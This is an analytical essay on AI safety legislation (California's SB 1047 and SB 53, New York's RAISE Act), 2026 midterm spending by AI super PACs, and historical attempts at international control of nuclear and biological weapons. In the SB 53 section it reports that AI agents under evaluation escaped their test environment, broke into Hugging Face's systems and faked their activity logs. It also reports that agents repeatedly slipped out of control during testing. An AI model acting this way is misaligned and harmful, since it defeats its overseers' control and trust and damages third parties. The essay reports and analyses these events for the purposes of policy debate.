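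The opponents used the harsher language. More than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in a letter warning that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech", LAist reported. Wiener recalls critics calling his side "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to slow technology down) and dismissing the risks as science fiction. He called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. But even that statement began with cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime. Hinton also talked about risks and the need for legislation "with real teeth".

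SB 1047 is therefore a doubtful example of adversary framing. Its supporters mostly described dangers and asked for precautions, and most of the labs opposed the bill because of what it would have required of them. Wiener also negotiated changes to the bill. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that he dropped a planned oversight agency and exempted researchers who spend less than $10 million adapting an open model.

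### The veto

The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also said that it applied regardless of whether a model was being used for something risky, and that any such law should rest on "empirical evidence and science".

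Newsom's first objection does not explain why he signed SB 53. That bill uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so on that point it is narrower than the bill he vetoed. Wiener could at least meet his demand for evidence.

The industry was pleased with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him, and an AI "hacker house" threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*).

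### The expert report and the second bill

Newsom then commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Its three leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The report, published in June 2025, recommended making developers disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and stressed independent evaluation. It advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger models add beyond that posed by search engines and other earlier technologies. In July Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on these recommendations and the report's motto, "trust, but verify".

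The table compares the two bills, based on the Assembly committee's analysis.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
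| Whistleblowers | Protected | Employees who work on serious risks protected; contractors excluded |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must report the incident to the appropriate authority within 24 hours. The bill forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Both bills included a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers.

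Apart from failing to publish or report something, the main way a developer can break the law is by breaking a promise in its own safety plan. A developer that makes few promises therefore faces little risk beyond embarrassment. The largest fine is also less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

Some of these limits were late concessions. Amendments in September 2025 removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the bill as weakened by industry lobbying.

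Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations supported it. OpenAI and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8. At the signing, Newsom described it as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

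### How much the gentler approach contributed

The supporters' own explanations suggest that Wiener succeeded with SB 53 because the bill's text had changed, and not simply because he had stopped fighting the labs. Anthropic's letter praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The California Chamber of Commerce had said of SB 1047 that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. A year later, the Chamber and its allies thanked Wiener for particular amendments and asked for more. People writing to a legislator would not normally mention his tone, so the letters can't be used to rule out its effect, but they contain plenty of reasons unrelated to it.

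Some of the language about the AI companies also remained unflattering. The expert report drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. Newsom still signed a bill based on the report.

The report probably mattered more than the tone. Newsom had asked for evidence, and he could now sign a bill that followed advice he had commissioned. Li's involvement made it awkward for opponents to call that advice alarmist. The trade groups quoted the report in their letter to argue that the bill departed from it. In a sense this changed the framing from one senator's warning to the governor's own policy, but the change had little to do with whether anyone named an enemy.

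Newsom probably signed SB 53 mostly because its duties were weaker, in fair part because of the expert report, and only a little because of friendlier language. If Wiener had sent him the text of SB 53 in 2024, even amid that summer's angry rhetoric, Newsom might well have signed it. A polite letter seems much less likely to have won the labs over to SB 1047's penalties. Politics would explain more of the difference, and content less, if SB 1047 was already a light bill, as thezvi thinks. That view is less persuasive because SB 53 dropped the release ban, the audits and the penalties for harm.

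Legislators passed both bills by wide margins. The bills had different outcomes only because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so any explanation of the difference is a judgment about one man's decisions.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by the Democratic assemblyman Alex Bores, offers a second test. It passed the legislature in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums had fallen to $1 million and $3 million by the time it became law, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act now defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

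*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's RAISE Act for a year, then declared their support a month after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. This fits the pattern in California, where the companies became less hostile after the duties were reduced. But RAISE is stricter than SB 53 in some ways, since developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and large developers must register with a permanent state office. The labs seem willing to accept reporting duties and a regulator, and to care much more about liability and fines.

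The same four companies support RAISE, but they have not accepted a limit like the one in SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. At a city council hearing in October 2026, their representatives would not commit to withholding a model that failed an independent safety test.

### The case for rules without a named enemy

Neither SB 53 nor RAISE names a company or a country. Both apply to anyone who trains a model above a certain size, with extra duties for those with enough revenue. Rules written this way still work if the public comes to distrust a different company or country. If distrust of OpenAI were the justification, the rules might lose support after OpenAI behaved well for a few years, even if a new competitor behaved badly.

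It also lets a lab support the rule without admitting wrongdoing. Anthropic told legislators that without SB 53, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with one another. A careful company can want a law that binds less careful rivals, but it can hardly join a campaign that treats all the labs as one adversary.

Regulators also need the labs' knowledge. According to the expert report, developers know the most about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Incident reports and safety plans give the state some of that knowledge, and legislators can use it to tighten the rules later. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, so starting with disclosure is a reasonable way to act before the evidence is complete.

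The drawback is that few people will protest over a disclosure threshold, so when lobbyists removed the audits from SB 53, the safety groups had no angry public to help restore them. Opponents can also use the language of risk just as effectively. The trade groups argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", which sounds more rigorous but would have been a reason to reopen the bill. Legislators can also set a threshold so high that nothing reaches it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, has said that when SB 53 passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report.

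### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 got its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to disclose it.

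SB 53's definitions help explain this. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so an official could have argued that this clause applied, but the state did not.

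Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored both bills, says SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. They may be right about the legal duties, but no one knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw, and both men backed the bill, which gives them a motive to think one would have. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

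Critics of the bargain see the episode as evidence that the companies wrote the law. If a company lost control of hundreds of agents and they attacked another company, the first company might not have to report this to the state. The late narrowing of the incident categories makes the critics' complaint hard to dismiss. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the rules for whistleblowers.

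Defenders can point to OpenAI's request in August that California extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, and it would have had much less reason to propose improving it if the state had forced it through over the industry's objections. But the request was narrow. It concerned conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI. Amendments like this can make a weak law strong, provided that legislators, not the labs, decide how far they go.

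Illinois has since passed a law of the same type, which takes effect in 2027. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in large states could be harder for the federal government to override. On balance, the bargain has produced a law that other states can easily copy and that has so far constrained the labs very little.

### In force, but hardly enforced

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A month later, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". No one appears to have been fined under the law. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

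California has acted against OpenAI, but under laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, issued subpoenas and sued on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and of thwarting his investigation, and says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's most aggressive move against a lab therefore names the lab as the culprit and relies mainly on laws the industry did not help negotiate.

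The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no one can have violated it yet. New York opened registration on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York seems to have prepared more than California, though incident reports will be confidential in both states.

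Both laws have so far survived federal attempts to override state AI rules. Musk, who backed SB 1047, has become a less reliable ally. His company xAI is suing to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, and Sokhansanj notes that its trade-secret and free-speech arguments could be used against other transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the training-data law instead of suing. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, has offered SB 53 as a national standard. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may already let developers comply by meeting a federal rule that is at least as strict.

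## The 2026 midterm campaigns against AI companies

Scott Wiener got an AI safety law passed in California partly by asking less of the labs. In the 2026 midterm elections, other campaigners tried to hurt the election chances of politicians who were friendly to the labs. They worked mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI investors had already set up their own super PACs to help politicians who favoured light regulation.

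On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Most of the AI industry's candidates in close races lost, and voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The evidence that naming AI companies as the enemy wins elections is fairly good where data centres are concerned, but poor for almost everything else.

### Three networks of super PACs

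Leading the Future, the industry's network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) summarises the network's beliefs that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states. The network promised to support candidates of either party who wanted a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase NOTUS called a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

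Public First started a few months later to counter it. Its spokesman is Brad Carson, who had fought preemption in Congress. The group argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the labs need binding rules that both parties support. It therefore ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, by Gage's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred spending its gifts on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because a nonprofit with $40 million for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

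The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, think the problem with AI is who controls it. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI company employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association. Rob Flaherty, one of Tomorrow Together's leaders, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups mostly attack candidates rather than promote them. They want to make AI money "politically toxic" and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. In October, the advocacy group Guardrails Action similarly warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

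Voters did not necessarily hear these beliefs. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, most of the ads paid for with AI money dealt with health care, the cost of living and corruption, and did not mention AI.

### Where the money went

Gage puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups together. Her figures come from the newsletter Transformer, which compiles them from reports to the Federal Election Commission. Transformer's editor argues openly for regulation, but the reports are public and a separate count is similar. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two trackers probably include slightly different committees.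 The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, so the November totals may change slightly. On either count, AI groups supplied only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) attributes to all outside groups.

Other figures are less reliable. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a second donation of $25 million. The rest may have been pledged but never paid, or affiliates may have spent it on things other than candidates.

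The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, was running. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, a third of all the safety and populist money, and the industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

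Both networks then became much more cautious. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Spending in safe seats makes a network's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which AI groups had taken as a model. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

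### Party and the results

The table sorts the candidates Gage names as winning or losing in November with AI money spent for or against them. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate group, favours AI and backs Republicans. The Republicans Flint and Buckhout appear twice because the industry backed them and the populists attacked them.

| Candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats backed by Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | none |
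| Republicans backed by Public First | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Democrat backed by Leading the Future | Moskowitz | none |
| Republicans backed by Leading the Future | none | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Republicans backed by Alliance for a Better Future | none | Collins, Rogers, Hinson |
| Republicans attacked by the populists | none | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan, Flint, Feely, Buckhout |
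| Democrat attacked by the populists | none | Gomez |

The populists' record of 11 wins in 11 races counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, since both groups attacked him. They beat ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Party alone correctly predicts the results for 22 of the 24 candidates in this table, with Democrats winning and Republicans losing. The exceptions are Pete Ricketts, a Republican who held his Senate seat in Nebraska, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman who lost his seat in Los Angeles. In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers also lost. A pro-AI group had spent about $1 million supporting him, although he had said that AI development must slow down.

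### What a fair comparison would need

Democrats took more than forty House seats from Republicans. They also took at least seven in the Senate, according to an early count in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* (2026), including their first in Kansas since 1932. In a year like that, a group that attacks vulnerable Republicans will look very effective regardless of what is in its advertisements. If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Results in a national wave are correlated, which makes a clean sweep even more likely. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

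Gomez's defeat is the populists' best piece of evidence, because a swing against Republicans cannot explain a Democrat's loss. But it is only one race, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning had records that favoured the AI industry. This means little without the equivalent share for Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans have such records, most of the losers will too.

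Polls differ on how much AI influenced voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share of any issue on his list, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Both results can be true, because a voter can call prices, corruption and AI all major factors but choose prices when a pollster allows only one answer. Buchanan's respondents also listed AI companies among the industries that Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. So AI may be a popular target without being the reason many people voted as they did. Hashim (2026) comes to much the same view in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, even though he supports regulation and has every reason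 to claim that voters demanded it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, by contrast, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

Candidates also combined this message with others. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In her advertisements, Andrews called Graham Trump's puppet and said she cared more about his data centre than about her constituents' grocery and rent costs. Leading the Future had spent more supporting Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election, $3.2 million according to the official record and $4.8 million according to press reports. The result doesn't show whether Andrews won because of data centres, Trump or prices.

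A fair comparison would use similar Republicans in similar districts, with ten facing advertisements about AI money and ten facing the same amount of advertising about health care. If support fell from the previous election by nine points in the first group and eight in the second, the AI message lowered support by about one point more than the health care message did. Campaigners would have to assign the messages at random, because they otherwise pick opponents who are already in trouble. Primaries avoid the problem of a national wave against one party, which makes the Bores race seem promising, but Bores and Lasher both ran on AI safety, so voters there were not choosing between messages.

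The election weakens an earlier warning from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group. Its report argued that hostility to technology companies had driven working-class voters away from Democrats, according to Saunders in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. Democrats ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres in more than 130 races in 2026, as Merchant notes in *A generative election* (2026), and won by a historic margin. The advertisements could still have lost them some votes in such a good year, but a large loss now looks unlikely.

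### Forty of 41 data-centre measures

Votes on data centres are clearer evidence because the ballot questions were only about data centres. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build. The only vote that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. These results are usually summarised as voters passing restrictions in 40 of 41 places, which is slightly wrong because 13 of the 40 were rejected proposals.

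Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, as Trapnell reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Piqua and Urbana in Ohio banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike on these measures. Politicians are further apart, with Republicans in Congress averaging 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97 on Newsweek's five-point scale, where five is most favourable. Few other causes in AI politics have had voters of both parties on the same side while their representatives disagreed.

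These 41 places are not a random sample, since questions often reach the ballot because local people are already angry. But opposition extends beyond them. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

People objected to data centres mainly because of electricity bills, pollution and water use. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called the buildings "soulless" and complained that nobody worked there. A voter in Piqua can share these objections without having any view about testing AI models or reporting accidents. A local ban is also more likely to move a data centre than to stop it if another town wants the tax revenue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills that parts of the country want the investment and that he would not favour a national ban.

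Judged by whether their proposals were adopted, these local campaigns did better by opposing a building than anyone has done by asking Congress to regulate the labs.

### Whether to bind the labs or beat them

Public First and the populists were on the same side in 2026, but their strategies conflict. Public First needs Republicans because it wants rules that survive a change of government, while the populists want voters to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by the end of October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Gage lists five Republicans as Public First's candidates, and four of them lost. They probably lost because they were Republicans, but Republicans thinking about 2028 have seen little evidence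 that supporting safety rules protects a candidate.

The attack on AI money had its clearest effect on donors. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew his $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, and an employee of Ron Conway, another early backer, said that Conway regretted giving. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network also spent $200,000 to support a Republican who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. The populists' attack was not the only cause of these changes. Hashim and Irwin also credit that summer's rogue AI incidents, and Transformer's own reporting helped provoke the staff revolt. Still, no one has shown that the advertisements had as much effect.

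The charge that AI money is toxic also applies to Public First, however, because its best-known donors are a frontier lab and the people who run it. Guardrails Alliance campaigns against AI industry money while taking donations from AI company employees. Its supporters can reasonably distinguish an engineer who wants her employer regulated from an investor who does not, but that distinction depends on what the donor wants, which a slogan about AI money leaves out.

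The winners do not agree on a policy either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture because so many different kinds of Democrat won. At the post-election discussion that Mills reported, the reform campaigner Nick Penniman wanted product liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate AI before release. Mamo, asked what to do for workers, admitted, "I don't think we have a robust policy response". This looks like the start of a negative coalition. Even so, Hashim expects Congress in early 2027 to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

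### Anthropic as ally and enemy

Anthropic is open to attack from two directions because it builds some of the most capable AI models and also funds a campaign to regulate the companies that build them.

The Trump administration treats Anthropic as an opponent. According to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*, the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government normally reserves such labels for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when the heads of the leading labs asked for slower development in September, Trump denounced "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it. His administration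 also attacked effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers and that has funded much AI safety research. Officials accused the movement of spreading "doom", and critics called the attack a distraction from the public's own worries, according to Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

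Some critics suspect, more specifically, that the labs want rules because rules would hurt their competitors. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) describes critics who think the safety campaign would push aside American companies with more open models. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that Anthropic's allies support organisations that warn about AI's harms. A lab can believe its warnings and also profit from the rules, so its donations don't reveal its motive. The text of the bill is better evidence. A rule with a high threshold, such as SB 53's revenue limit, burdens Anthropic and spares most small rivals, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hurt them.

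Money from an AI lab helps a coalition but also exposes it to attack. Public First could not have matched Leading the Future without wealthy donors from the AI industry. But their support lets one opponent call the cause a corporate scheme and another call it partisan, and the populists' slogans help make the first charge more believable.

### Lawsuits and an attack

Some opponents of the labs went to court in the same months. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors from ChatGPT. Hashim and Irwin say the attorneys general modeled the suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In November California sued over the Hugging Face attack. In both suits, states are trying to bind a company under ordinary law, and a court can grant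 what they ask for without deciding whether AI is good or bad.

On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer group that had also tracked the super PACs, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They make no exception for Anthropic, despite its support for regulation. If the argument succeeds, lawyers will advise every chief executive to stop giving such warnings, and campaigners for safety rules would lose some of their most persuasive witnesses.

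In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters, the company said. Nobody was hurt. Altman responded by asking for calmer language about AI and the people who build it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most powerful systems, condemned the attack. An attack like this has no bearing on whether criticism of the labs is right, but it helps them politically because it makes them the victims and lets them portray harsh criticism as dangerous.

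### The devil shift

People in a long political fight tend to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they really are. The political scientists Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin called this the devil shift in a 1987 paper of that name. They studied a dispute over development around Lake Tahoe and found that participants tended to judge their opponents more harshly, and rate them as more influential, than others in the dispute did. This was especially true when the two sides' beliefs were far apart. The evidence is limited because those others might have been wrong too.

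Elections test claims about an opponent's power better than claims about its malice. When Leading the Future launched, Hashim thought it looked ready to dominate the midterms. Instead, it spent less than its opponents and lost all three competitive races that Gage says it picked. Fear of the network may have contributed to those losses by bringing in the donors who outspent it. Trump's claim of a conspiracy is a clearer example of an exaggerated threat. He was responding to the heads of rival companies, and senior people at two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had funded opposing super PACs.

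Overrating an opponent can also make it more powerful. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and the same fear would have helped Leading the Future even if it had spent nothing. Every campaigner who called the network unstoppable added a little to that fear. The November results should make members of Congress less afraid.

The devil shift probably helps hold a coalition together during a campaign, since people do not desert when they think the enemy is about to win. It does more harm when legislators write a law. Hashim expects the AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation before the 2028 election, much as OpenAI did when it asked California to extend SB 53. A legislator who wants to bind the labs by law can accept such an offer and add to it, but she will find it hard to explain accepting their amendments if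 she has spent a year telling voters that the labs are corrupt and all-powerful.

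## Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI as common enemies of humanity

Campaigners who name the labs as the enemy need the support of voters and legislators in only one country, but those who name AI itself need rival governments to act together, because a limit on American developers alone would leave everyone else free to build the same systems. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments that try to unite against a dangerous technology rarely succeed. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended his dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto in October 2022. He died five months later, so others have had to apply his theory to events since then.

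### Two accounts of the same danger

In Sears's theory, the great powers decide whether anyone acts, and two accounts of the danger compete within each of them. In one, which he called humanity securitization, the technology threatens everyone and governments must control it jointly. In the other, national securitization, the threat is that a rival will get the technology first, so the government must get it before the rival does. Joint action becomes possible when humanity securitization prevails among the great powers, but when national securitization prevails, they fear their rivals more than the technology.

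The two accounts can agree on nearly all the facts. A general who believes that AI could kill everyone may conclude that nobody should build it, or that China must not build it first. Vivid warnings about a technology's power therefore help both sides, so frightening governments may not lead them to cooperate.

Sears thought three conditions decide which account wins.

1. How stable the balance of power is. A state that is overtaking its rival, or losing its lead, has more to fear from holding back.
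2. Who has influence over the government, and what they want. Scientists, generals and companies tend to describe the same technology differently.
3. What the leaders themselves believe about the threat.

He examined three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

### The Baruch Plan

The argument over atomic energy began before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, because he expected an arms race if Stalin learned of it some other way. Stalin's spies were already telling him about it. That September the two leaders rejected Bohr's idea and agreed that someone should make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

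After Hiroshima, the new United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. An American committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked out a plan for it in March 1946. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from making bombs, since a power programme and a weapons programme use much of the same material and equipment. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such mine or plant in other hands would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its owner's intentions.

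Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented the plan to the commission in June 1946. He appealed to the delegates on behalf of humanity, telling them that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". But he had changed the plan so that violators would be punished swiftly and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would also keep its bombs until the system was working.

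Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counter-offer, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Americans feared that Stalin would sign the ban and build bombs in secret. The Soviets feared that, while only the Americans had the bomb, foreigners would survey Soviet territory and an authority with a pro-American majority would run part of Soviet industry. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. In July, during the talks, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

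The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. The war had just overturned the balance of power, and the scientists who wanted international control had less influence than the officials who wanted to keep an advantage. Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, thought the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to end the American monopoly, and he probably would not have changed his mind however Baruch had worded his speech.

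### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which diplomats had until then discussed together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union objected at first. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up the American biological weapons programme, and in 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force three years later. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and must destroy any they have. More than 180 states have joined.

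The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and the Soviet government would not have let foreigners examine either. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs would be useful on a battlefield, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also wanted to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries might acquire.

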